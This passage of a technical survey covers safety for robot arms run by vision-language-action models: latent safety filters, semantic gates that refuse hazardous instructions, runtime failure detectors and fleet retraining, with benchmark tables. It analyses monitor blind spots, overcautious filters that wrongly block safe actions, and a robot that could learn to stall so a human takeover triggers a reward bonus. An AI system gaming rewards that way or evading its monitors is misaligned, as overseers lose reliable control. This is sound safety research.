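An ellipsoid is a reasonable model of a bottle but a poor one of spilled coffee or a bag about to tear. For such hazards, designers can use the latent safety filters mentioned earlier, which work on image features, the numbers a vision network computes from a picture. The filter learns from examples of failure labeled by the designer to estimate how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Like other reachability filters, it takes over only when the policy's next action would leave too little safety margin.

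*AnySafe* (2025) describes such a filter for a real Franka arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. The operator specifies the hazard while the robot is in use by supplying an image of the objects where they should not be. Training the filter's world model took 1,300 recorded movements, most of them random.

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five general-purpose vision models as the basis for these filters. They used simulated robots and cars with ordinary controllers instead of VLA models. The best all-round choice was a compact version of the features from DINOv2, a model trained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs. The table gives the average number of time steps per episode that the robot spent in a failure state over 50 episodes, with the success rate in brackets.

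| Task | No filter | Vision model unchanged | Vision model trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | 5.0 (36%) | 1.3 (34%) | 0.4 (44%) |
| Car drives past two obstacles, seen from above | 8.2 (98%) | 5.0 (98%) | 0.6 (98%) |
| Car reaches a goal among hazards, seen from the car | 61.1 (100%) | 48.6 (44%) | 30.7 (26%) |

Training the vision model further, along with the filter, usually made the filter safer. On the last task, the filter halved violations but also prevented the car from reaching its goal in about three-quarters of episodes. Some filters increased violations. On the apple task, one based on the older ResNet-50 model averaged 5.4 violations, compared with 5.0 without a filter. The features that best distinguished safe images from unsafe ones did not always produce the best filter, so a designer can't choose a vision model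 by testing its image classification alone.

Filters can become overcautious because their features omit something important. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce nearly the same features, the filter must block both or allow both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found that almost every safe movement was indistinguishable from some dangerous one when the filter used features designed for planning, compared with fewer than half when it used features trained specifically for safety. With both thresholds set by conformal calibration at a level of 2%, the filter with safety features blocked about half as many safe actions as the one with planning features.

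### Gates that judge meaning

None of these geometric filters would prevent a robot from putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. The tray is the destination, so a filter like KNOWS removes it from the list of obstacles, and the pan can melt it without any collision. Preventing this requires knowledge that pans get hot and that plastic melts. Developers usually use a large vision-language model for this, which examines the scene and the instruction and decides whether the robot should go ahead.

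The fifth suite of LIBERO-Safety tests this kind of judgment with instructions that a robot should refuse. The easiest level contains openly harmful requests, the middle level requests that would end badly for physical reasons, and the hardest level requests that are dangerous only because of something else in the scene. Cui and colleagues showed each instruction with a still image to two models designed for robots:

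| Kind of hazard | Refused by RoboBrain2.0-7B | Refused by RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 80% | 56% |
| Bad physical consequences | 40% | 72% |
| Danger hidden in the context | 20% | 36% |

RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical properties before it answers, did better on the two harder levels but refused only 56% of the openly harmful requests. Both models accepted most of the requests whose danger depended on the context. These requests are probably the most relevant for a warehouse, where few people will ask the robot to break something but a customer may well order bleach and a cleaner that reacts with it. Because a model that refuses everything would have a 100% refusal rate, Cui and colleagues added harmless instructions in a further test.

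Google DeepMind developed the ASIMOV series of benchmarks for this purpose. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) introduced the second version, which covers common-sense facts such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a robot should not hand hot coffee to a child. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic along with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests whether a reasoning model that supervises a VLA model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

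Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in that release, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model card (2026). Google DeepMind says it is the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. The model halts the robot when a person comes close and lets it resume only once the area is empty, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

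A model's ability to stop the robot does not replace the scanner at the packing station. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the stopping feature in its robotics models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The vision-language model that named hazards in Agarwal's tests was also slow, taking more than a second per answer on a laptop, and a person can walk almost two metres in that time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining a reasoning model that judges what a task means with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

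A gate that judges meaning also has to be right very often, because a busy robot requires so many decisions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Suppose a warehouse sends its robots 10,000 instructions, ten of which are dangerous because of their context. A gate that refuses 36% of the dangerous instructions and 1% of the harmless ones would stop about four dangerous instructions, let six through and wrongly refuse about 100 harmless ones.

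## Laboratory tests of failure detectors on real robots

A failure detector can detect problems during a task, such as a mug slipping out of the gripper, that a gate that only checks instructions would miss. On a real robot, the detector has to handle camera noise, soft cloth and sliding objects. A person has to reset the table after every episode, so tests on real robots are much smaller than those in simulation, often with only ten or twenty failures per task. In most of them, the researchers recorded the alarms but let the robot continue, so the results don't show directly whether acting on an alarm would have changed the outcome.

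### Erratic motion and stalled progress

Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, uses STAC to catch erratic failures and a vision-language model to catch failures of task progress. At each call, STAC adds the latest disagreement between successive action chunks to a running total, so steady jitter eventually sets off the alarm even if no single jump is large.

The vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons in steps before it outputs "ok" or "failure". It needs the times because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike in a short clip. Execution stops if either detector raises an alarm.

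*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* tested Sentinel on diffusion policies for mobile robots that handle objects. Agia's list of tasks includes closing a box and covering an object in simulation, and tucking in a chair on a real robot. Across the simulated and real tests, Sentinel caught more than 97% of failures, and 18% more than either of its two detectors alone.

GPT-4o, the vision-language model, took 14 seconds on average to respond. The paper considers this delay acceptable because failures of progress rarely need an urgent response. At the packing station, a response after 14 seconds could still stop a box with the wrong charger from leaving the bench, but it would come too late to save a falling mug.

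### Detectors that need no failures

Failures are slow to collect, and some cause damage. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier classifier that needed about 2,000 extra robot trajectories, or roughly two hours of running. The paper's own system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful episodes and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies over time.

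"Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?" compares several scores and recommends a new one called logpZO. A flow-matching network turns observations into noise, the reverse of a policy's action expert, which turns noise into actions. The network is trained on observations O from successful episodes, so it maps a familiar observation to ordinary random noise Z and an unfamiliar one to a point farther from zero. The score is the squared length |Z|². If Z has 100 numbers, ordinary noise has a squared length of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 180 would stand out clearly.

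Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a real robot as it folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. During some folding attempts, a person pulled the towel away. In others, the towel started crumpled with a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they gave the robot a green towel, though it had trained only with white and grey ones. The robot could still succeed in all these conditions, so a detector that reacted to every change would have raised false alarms. They report that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate overall than STAC and an older detector based on clustering.

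FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), also needs no examples of failure. It measures how unfamiliar an observation is with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to imitate its output on familiar observations. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar observations, so FIPER uses the size of the error as its first score. It combines these errors over a sliding time window because recent policies often recover when observations are only briefly unfamiliar. The second score is the entropy of a batch of sampled action chunks, which is high when the samples scatter widely. FIPER uses this score instead of STAC because STAC tends to flag the moment when a policy chooses between two good grasps as a possible failure.

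Neither FIPER nor the logpZO score is consistently better. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran both on the same recordings of a two-armed robot. FIPER had the higher balanced accuracy for picking up cubes (0.800 against 0.632). The logpZO score was more accurate for stacking plates (0.893 against 0.759) and folding cloth (0.650 against 0.513, where FIPER was hardly better than guessing).

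### Combining feature distance and chunk consistency

VLA-FAIL, the detector by Seligmann and colleagues, also combines two scores and needs no examples of failure, but it avoids drawing many samples. Its first score measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. Just before its output, the network has one feature vector, or token, for each of the H commands in the chunk. VLA-FAIL computes a separate mean and covariance for each position from the training data, and the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance across positions.

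The separate averages matter because the network represents a command the robot will execute now differently from one it will execute a second later. With X-VLA, the smaller of the two models tested, using a single average for all positions cut the detector's score on one task from 1.00 to 0.67.

VLA-FAIL takes these features from the first step of flow matching, using its single stored noise sample. At later steps, the partly refined action chunk already depends on the scene, so no single value would be normal for every scene.

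The second score measures how far the new chunk departs from the unexecuted part of the old one. For each of the three directions d, it divides the average disagreement between the two by v_d, the distance the new chunk covers in that direction:

c = (1/3) Σ_d (average |old − new|) / v_d

A disagreement of one centimetre counts as 0.5 in a direction where the hand is about to move two centimetres, and as 0.05 where it is about to move 20. This makes the detector stricter during slow, precise work. A running average, s ← 0.9s + 0.1c, then smooths the score c so that one change of plan doesn't set off the alarm. This also delays the alarm, because after a lasting rise in c, s takes seven calls to rise half as far.

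An alarm sounds if either score passes its own threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested this rule with π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks:

- Blocks: stack one small wooden block on another.
- Drawer: open a drawer, put all the red cubes in it and close it.
- Cups: put any cup into another that it fits.
- Kitchen: take the lid off a toy pot, move a carrot into the pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
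- Stack T: stand a T-shaped object upright and balance a second one on it.
- Mixer: open a toy mixer, put in the cup that the instruction names and close it.

Most combinations of task and policy had roughly 80 episodes, and π0.5 on Cups had more than 200. Typically, about 50 episodes in each set had familiar layouts, and 30 had unfamiliar ones in which the task was still possible. Every episode ran to the time limit, even after a success, so its length didn't reveal the outcome.

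The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of episodes that failed. The comparison methods are STAC, FIPER's entropy score, and a method that tests how well the policy's network can reconstruct the chunk after noise is added to it.

| Task | Policy | Episodes that failed | Chunk consistency | Feature distance | Either | Best rival |
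|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 54% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 29% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 28% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 47% | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Cups | π0.5 | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 53% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
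| Stack T | X-VLA | 79% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 66% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 36% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Chunk consistency worked best where a failing robot made fast, jerky movements, as on Blocks. Feature distance was better at catching a robot that kept repeating the same attempt or made a habitual movement that didn't fit the scene. It also tended to raise the alarm earlier. On Drawer with X-VLA, feature distance scored 0.19 and chunk consistency 0.33 on a combined measure of precision and delay, where lower is better. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.71.

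Every detector was weak with π0.5 on Drawer and Cups, where the best scores were 0.72 and 0.63. Every method except STAC did well on both tasks with X-VLA, so the tasks alone can't explain the weak results. A warehouse that changes its robots' policy should therefore retest its detector, even if the job stays the same.

The "either" rule helps when one score fails on a task, but a weak score can also make the pair perform worse than the strong score alone. On Kitchen with π0.5, chunk consistency scored 0.99 alone but only 0.74 when paired with feature distance. Feature distance in this setting also varied a great deal with the choice of stored noise sample.

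The failure detectors ranked differently on the real robot than in simulation. With X-VLA, STAC scored close to 1.00 on all four suites of LIBERO-Plus, but only 0.18 on the real Drawer task, below the 0.29 expected from guessing.

Seligmann and colleagues then used 20 successful calibration episodes to set two thresholds, each with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few episodes, each threshold is the highest peak score among them. Together, the two thresholds caught every failure on Kitchen with X-VLA, but only 33% on Mixer with π0.5. They should raise false alarms on at most about 10% of successful episodes on average, but on Drawer with π0.5 they did so on 33%.

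The method also misses failures in which both the features and the plan look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction.

### Reading task progress from the policy

A policy that pauses beside a mug may have features that look familiar and plans that agree with each other, but the job is falling behind schedule. *Progress Probes P²* detects this with a linear readout of π0.5's internal activity. The probe learns from successful demonstrations to estimate the share of the task that remains, which is 1 − t/T at time t in a demonstration of length T. The score is the difference between the estimate ẑ and the share that should remain according to the average length T̄ of a successful run:

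s = ẑ − (1 − t/T̄)

Suppose a successful order takes 15 seconds on average. After nine seconds, 40% of the work should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and triggers no alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on a real Franka arm with six tasks, such as stacking blocks, moving an open bag of sweets and pouring coffee beans. Each task had ten successes and ten failures. A person marked when each failure began, and all later moments counted as failed. The table compares detectors by AUROC over individual moments and includes the unweighted mean over the six real tasks. Robometer is a large vision-language model trained to judge progress from robot videos. For this comparison, the researchers trained it further on their own simulated or real episodes.

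| Detector | Simulation | Real arm, mean | Real arm, worst and best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.47 and 0.94 |
| Progress Probes | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.26 and 0.92 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.53 and 0.95 |
| FIPER, unfamiliarity | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 and 0.82 |
| FIPER, entropy | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.50 and 0.68 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.38 and 0.80 |
| STAC | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 and 0.59 |

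The paper reports an average of 0.78 for its own probe and 0.69 for logpZO, but these figures don't match the simple averages of its task scores, which are close and put logpZO slightly ahead. SAFE-MLP, whose training data included failures, did as well as any detector in simulation but fell to 0.58 on the real arm.

The probe did worst at pouring coffee beans, where a spill can follow an ordinary movement and covers only a small part of the image. It scored 0.26 there after training on all six tasks, but probes trained on three other tasks averaged 0.84 on the same episodes. This large difference makes it hard to predict how the probe would do on a new task.

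The score also depends on elapsed time. Once an attempt has lasted longer than the average success, the expected time remaining is negative, and the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays the same. Since the failed moments come late in an episode, elapsed time may account for part of the result.

For the bags and the coffee beans, an alarm is of little use unless it comes before the spill. The moment-by-moment AUROC mainly measures how well a detector recognizes the spill afterwards. The paper reports alarm times only for simulation, where the probe's average alarm came 60% of the way through the episode. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

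### Predicting the risk of the next action

*ReAP* is designed to warn of failures before the robot acts. Its first part, a visual detector, compresses the camera images into a short vector z and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. In training, the target risk stays at 0 throughout successful episodes and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during failed ones, so nobody has to mark when a failure began.

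The second part takes z and the first ten commands of the proposed chunk and predicts what z will be after the robot executes them. The same detector then scores this predicted z. For example, if the gripper is about to close beside the mug, the current image may look normal while the predicted result looks like a failure. As in VLA-FAIL, either part can raise the alarm.

Ten commands give little warning, because an arm that runs at 50 commands a second gets through them in a fifth of a second. In simulation with π0, looking one command ahead worked almost as well as looking ten ahead, scoring 0.745 rather than 0.755 on *ReAP*'s main measure. Much of the system's advantage may therefore come from its visual training and from using two alarms.

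Liu and colleagues ran the system live on a robot with two AgileX PIPER arms, using π0.5 policies trained separately for three tasks. They recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, then ran the other detectors on the recordings. Each task had 40 test episodes. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Detector | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
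| SAFE-MLP | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| logpZO | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| STAC | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |

The paper's main measure also rewards speed. If N failures occur, and the alarm for failure i comes at time tᵢ in an episode of length Tᵢ, it is

½ [(1/N) Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + share of successes without an alarm]

where the sum covers only the failures that the detector caught. ReAP scored 0.603, 0.818 and 0.718 on the three tasks. SAFE-MLP did slightly better on the cloth, with 0.624.

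The difference between the two measures gives a rough idea of when ReAP's alarms came. On the plates, the difference is 0.082. Twice that, 0.164, is the share of failures caught multiplied by their average alarm time as a fraction of the episode. A balanced accuracy of 0.900 means that ReAP caught at least 80% of the failures, so its alarms came on average between 16% and 21% of the way through the episode. The range is 16–27% for the cubes and 22–52% for the cloth.

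That would often leave time to act, but the real-robot results don't show when the failures began. In simulation, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark when each failure began. For the failures ReAP caught, its alarms came before that point by an average of 8% of the episode with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. In a 30-second packing episode, this would be 2.4 and 1.4 seconds, enough to stop an arm but hardly enough for a person to look up and decide what to do.

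### Computing time

A slow monitor can cause trouble in two ways. If the robot waits for it, the policy's commands rest on older images. If the robot doesn't wait, the alarm may come after the arm has begun the bad movement. Liu and colleagues timed several monitors with π0.5 on the same graphics card:

| Monitor | Total per call | Added to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 67 ms | – |
| SAFE-MLP | 67 ms | about 0 ms |
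| logpZO | 77 ms | 10 ms |
| ReAP, action prediction | 81 ms | 14 ms |
| STAC | 224 ms | 157 ms |
| FIPER | 225 ms | 158 ms |
| Diff-DAgger | 776 ms | 708 ms |

STAC and FIPER need 32 sampled action chunks per call and add a delay of about 160 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels about 16 centimetres. Diff-DAgger, the reconstruction method that Seligmann and colleagues also used as a baseline, takes longer than the half-second of movement that π0.7 executes from a chunk. ReAP's visual detector takes 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the policy, so it can check every new image.

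VLA-FAIL raises the time per call from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 for X-VLA, on a different card. Progress Probes' readout takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer, because it reads activity that the policy has already computed. The progress readout is the fastest of these methods, but its alarms in simulation came later on average than those of SAFE-LSTM.

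### What ten failures can show

The π0.5 policy stacked the plates in 75% of attempts, which implies about ten failures in 40 episodes. If a detector catches nine failures out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 55% to almost 100%. Reliably distinguishing a detector that catches 80% of failures from one that catches 90% would require about 200 failures for each detector if they were tested separately. Running both detectors on the same recordings, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the number required, but ten is still too few.

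AUROC is also imprecise when a test has few episodes. With ten successes and ten failures, a score of 0.8 for whole episodes has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. Thousands of camera frames do little to narrow that margin if they come from only 20 episodes. Small tests can still reveal a large effect, such as STAC's sharp drop in performance on some of the real tasks, or show that a monitor is fast enough to run.

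Laboratory tests are a poor guide to what share of alarms would be correct in deployment, because researchers deliberately provoke failures with unfamiliar layouts. On Blocks with π0.5, 90% of VLA-FAIL's alarms were correct, but about 60% of the test episodes were failures, partly because the researchers had set aside 20 successful episodes for calibration. On a packing arm that fails in 4% of orders, the same detection and false-alarm rates (82% and 14%) would make only 20% of alarms correct.

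### After the alarm

The simplest response to a detected failure is to stop, as Sentinel does. Stopping prevents further damage, but it leaves the order unfinished and may leave the robot holding a mug in the air. A robot can also back up to a safer position and try again, or call a person.

Retrying can reduce failures even when many alarms are false. Suppose the detector from the ten-episode example watches a policy that succeeds 96% of the time, and every alarm leads to one fresh attempt with the same chance of success. In 1,000 orders, the detector would flag 30 of the 40 failures and 160 of the 960 successes. After the retries, about 18 orders would end in failure instead of 40. If retries after real failures worked only half the time, because a glossy bag is still hard to grasp, the total would be about 31. Retrying also can't fix irreversible failures, such as a broken mug.

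Many policies also recover poorly from failures. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training on flawless demonstrations, which never show what to do after a missed grasp or a dropped object. Its method teaches a policy to respond with a "Retry" or a "Reset". *FailSafe* (2025) creates training examples in simulation by shifting, turning or freezing the robot at a random point so that the task fails, and pairs each failure with commands that correct it.

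Failure-Aware Recovery, from the thesis *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, leaves the policy unchanged. It runs on a small SO-101 arm controlled by a model on a distant server. The arm keeps executing queued commands while the server computes the next chunk, so after a missed grasp it may carry nothing to the box. The system deals with this in four steps:

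1. It compares the commands in the queue with the position of the gripper and the load on its motor. If the gripper should be holding something but has closed on nothing, or the object has slipped out, it declares a failure.
2. It discards the queued commands, which assume that the grasp worked.
3. It makes a short recovery movement within set limits.
4. It refreshes the information on the server and asks for a new chunk from the arm's current position.

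In tests where people followed a script to make the gripper close on nothing, the system raised task success from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. It needed no extra sensors and added almost no delay. The alarm clearly changed the outcome, although it came after the mistake. An empty grasp is easy to undo because the object is usually still within reach. But the script produced the same failure that the system is designed to detect, so the results don't show how often it would help in ordinary work. The system also wouldn't detect a firm grasp on the wrong object.

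A person can handle a wider range of problems, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest human takeover as the next step for VLA-FAIL. The number of alarms then becomes the main constraint. At 190 alarms per 1,000 orders and 30 seconds per order, one packing arm would raise an alarm about every two and a half minutes, and ten arms together would raise one about every 16 seconds.

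## Experiments in which robot fleets retrain on deployment data

When a worker takes over from a robotic packing arm to save an order, the warehouse can record the correction and use it to help train the next version of the policy. The usual method is based on DAgger (2011). The policy acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it gets into, and engineers add these to the training data and retrain. The new data includes examples of recovering from mistakes, which flawless demonstrations lack.

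At the packing station, one round of this cycle would have seven steps:

1. A monitor or a watching worker notices that the arm is in trouble.
2. The worker takes control, on site or remotely, and hands it back once the arm is on course.
3. The software records the images, the commands that moved the arm, and whether the policy, the worker or a safety gate chose each command.
4. Engineers select the stretches to train on and decide how much each should count.
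5. They retrain the policy.
6. They test the new version against the old one.
7. They load the new version onto the arms, with a monitor and thresholds to match.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that adding corrections to the data helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Mistakes at any step can leave the corrections inaccurate or incomplete.

### Who notices the trouble

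In a human-gated system, such as HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in, while in a robot-gated system the robot requests help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) has the robot request help when a situation is unfamiliar, and also when it is familiar but the robot predicts that it will probably fail. People then don't have to watch constantly, but the training data depends on what the robot's monitor can detect.

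Suppose a packing arm fails in 40 of 1,000 orders. In 30 of them the gripper misses and the monitor raises an alarm, while in the other 10 the arm packs the wrong charger, which the monitor does not flag. If workers correct only the flagged orders, and retraining eliminates the missed grasps, the failure rate falls from 4% to 1%. But the monitor's detection rate falls from 75% to zero, and anyone who counts only alarms will conclude that the robot no longer fails. Checking a random sample of unflagged orders would reveal the problem.

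People also step in selectively. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight participants supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, of which about 40,000 were under human control. The researchers trained a separate value function V to estimate how promising each state s was, and measured progress over the last k steps as

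V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k})

Participants tended to take over after V had levelled off or dropped. The robot's latest action was about as good when they stepped in as when they didn't. A dataset of takeovers may therefore contain many stalls and few sudden mistakes.

The corrections were often imperfect. By the same kind of estimate, they were worse than ordinary human demonstrations and worse than the actions that the robots' eventual policies chose in the same states. Some of this gap may come from differences in approach, such as when a person grasps from the left but the policy has learned to grasp from the right. The estimate also came from a trained policy, so it may underrate good actions that this policy wouldn't take.

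Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints for exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small reward to every step under human control. If this bonus counted towards the value of earlier steps, the robot would learn to get stuck so that a person would take over and trigger the bonus. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. One includes the bonus and is used to guide the policy, while the other excludes it and is used for all predictions of future reward.

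They also used the method to improve a pretrained VLA model on a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the strongest rival method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans successfully in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the rival, but that difference could be due to chance.

The timing of a robot's request for help also matters. If the robot asks too early, it interrupts an attempt that might have succeeded, and the person demonstrates something the policy could already do. If it asks too late, the attempt has already failed. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies takeover timing as a key factor in robot-gated learning and refines that timing by combining a monitor called Bridge-PCA with feedback from the expert.

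### Which actions to keep

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of up to 96 robots by Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes in detail how human corrections were recorded and selected for training. Its software labels each frame to show whether a person or the policy chose the action. The policy outputs commands in chunks of 30, enough for one second of movement, and a chunk qualifies for training only if a person chose every command in it.

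The software also drops the first few chunks after each takeover, because people hesitate or move abruptly as they take the controls. Training on the hesitant frames could teach the policy to pause in the situations where it most needs to act. A three-second takeover lasts 90 frames and contains 61 complete chunks, one for each possible starting frame. Dropping the first ten would leave 51.

A second filter removes samples with unusually high training error, which made up about 5–10% of the batches the researchers inspected. They acknowledge that a sample with high error could equally be a mistake by the person or an unusual correction that the policy badly needs.

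Software faults can corrupt the record without anyone noticing. If a robot's control program crashes while a server is computing its next action, the reply may reach the restarted program, which would store it with the wrong image. The system prevents this by tagging each request with the identity of the program that sent it and discarding replies that don't match. Each reply also includes the version of the policy that produced it.

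Engineers must then decide how heavily to weight the corrections. If human takeovers supply 5% of the frames but half of each training batch, the policy trains on each takeover frame 19 times as often as on each remaining frame. This helps it learn rare recoveries, but it also gives clumsy corrections the same extra weight.

### Sirius and ARMADA

Sirius (2022) was an early system that retrained on data from its own deployment. A person watched the robot at all times and took over when necessary. The system used the history of takeovers to estimate which actions to trust and weighted the training data accordingly. Its successor, Sirius-Fleet (2024), extended the approach to fleets and many tasks, and used a visual world model to help monitor the robots.

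*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) aims to let one person supervise several robots. Its failure detector compares the policy's internal features during an attempt with those from the demonstrations. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot joins a queue for an idle operator. The arm can also rewind to the latest moment when the failure score was at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the objects back. Otherwise, the operator might have to start from a scene that is almost impossible to fix, such as marbles scattered across the table.

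They tested the system with a real robot arm on four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The policy was a diffusion policy, not a VLA model. It began with 50 demonstrations per task and went through three rounds of attempts, with retraining after the first and second.

The share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA also raised success rates by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. Its drop in human control was larger partly because it started from a higher level, as rewinding required more human control in the first round. A test without rewinding produced noticeably smaller gains, so much of ARMADA's advantage may come from better corrections. Rewinding also requires someone at the table to restore the scene, which a remote operator can't do.

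Some failures remained after retraining. The policy still misjudged how far the mug had turned or how deeply the gripper held the cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in perception, which more examples of the right movement can't fully correct.

### Learning from unaided attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a VLA model on its own attempts as well as on demonstrations and corrections. Their method, RECAP, uses a second network to estimate the value V of each observation o, which is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. Every step costs one point, so the advantage of what the robot does over the next N steps is

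A = −N + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

If the estimate is 500 steps to go and falls to 430 after 50 steps, then A = −50 − 430 + 500 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If the robot instead drops the object and the estimate rises to 600, A is −150. The software adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input when A exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. These labels let the model train on both good and bad actions. During deployment, the software adds the positive label to the input so that the model produces good actions.

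RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever its estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but add that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts vary in quality. The evidence from Q-OIL suggests that the rule labels some poor actions positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps the rule in a version of RECAP for humanoid robots in shops.

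Robots can improve without any corrections. In the test on folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds with no human help, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In another test, the policy at first often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, on-robot data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with a model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

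### Sixteen robots with one shared policy

RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of data and retraining, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, retrained continuously. Sixteen two-armed AgiBot robots sent data from their attempts at eight tasks to a central computer. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery store, and four were long jobs such as brewing tea and packing shoes. The shared policy, based on π0.5, first trained on 652 hours of earlier data, including failures and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored failure modes. It then trained online for four hours while the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of new data.

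The method trains a critic to estimate the value of a proposed action chunk, and nudges the policy towards chunks with higher values. Human takeovers make the critic harder to train, because when a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the critic can also learn to assign a high value to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. During the online stage, the researchers therefore had the critic look only one chunk ahead. They found that longer spans worked less well, possibly because these mixed the policy's actions with a person's.

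| Method | Grocery tasks, average | Tea | Fruit juice | Cocktail | Shoes | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| New method, earlier data only | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| New method, with online training | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

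Wang and colleagues call the 0.95 average a 95% success rate, but only the grocery figures are ordinary success rates. On the long tasks, human raters scored each step, giving half a point for a step with a small flaw or a single retry. The 0.89 for tea therefore doesn't mean that 89% of attempts produced a proper pot of tea.

The central computer sent a new policy to every robot after every 50 training steps, and the robots loaded it between attempts. The paper describes no test of a new version before release, and it lists the lack of an explicit model of safety as a limitation. A bad version might cause a few failed attempts in a laboratory with operators standing by, but in a warehouse it would reach every arm at about the same time.

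### Ninety-six robots

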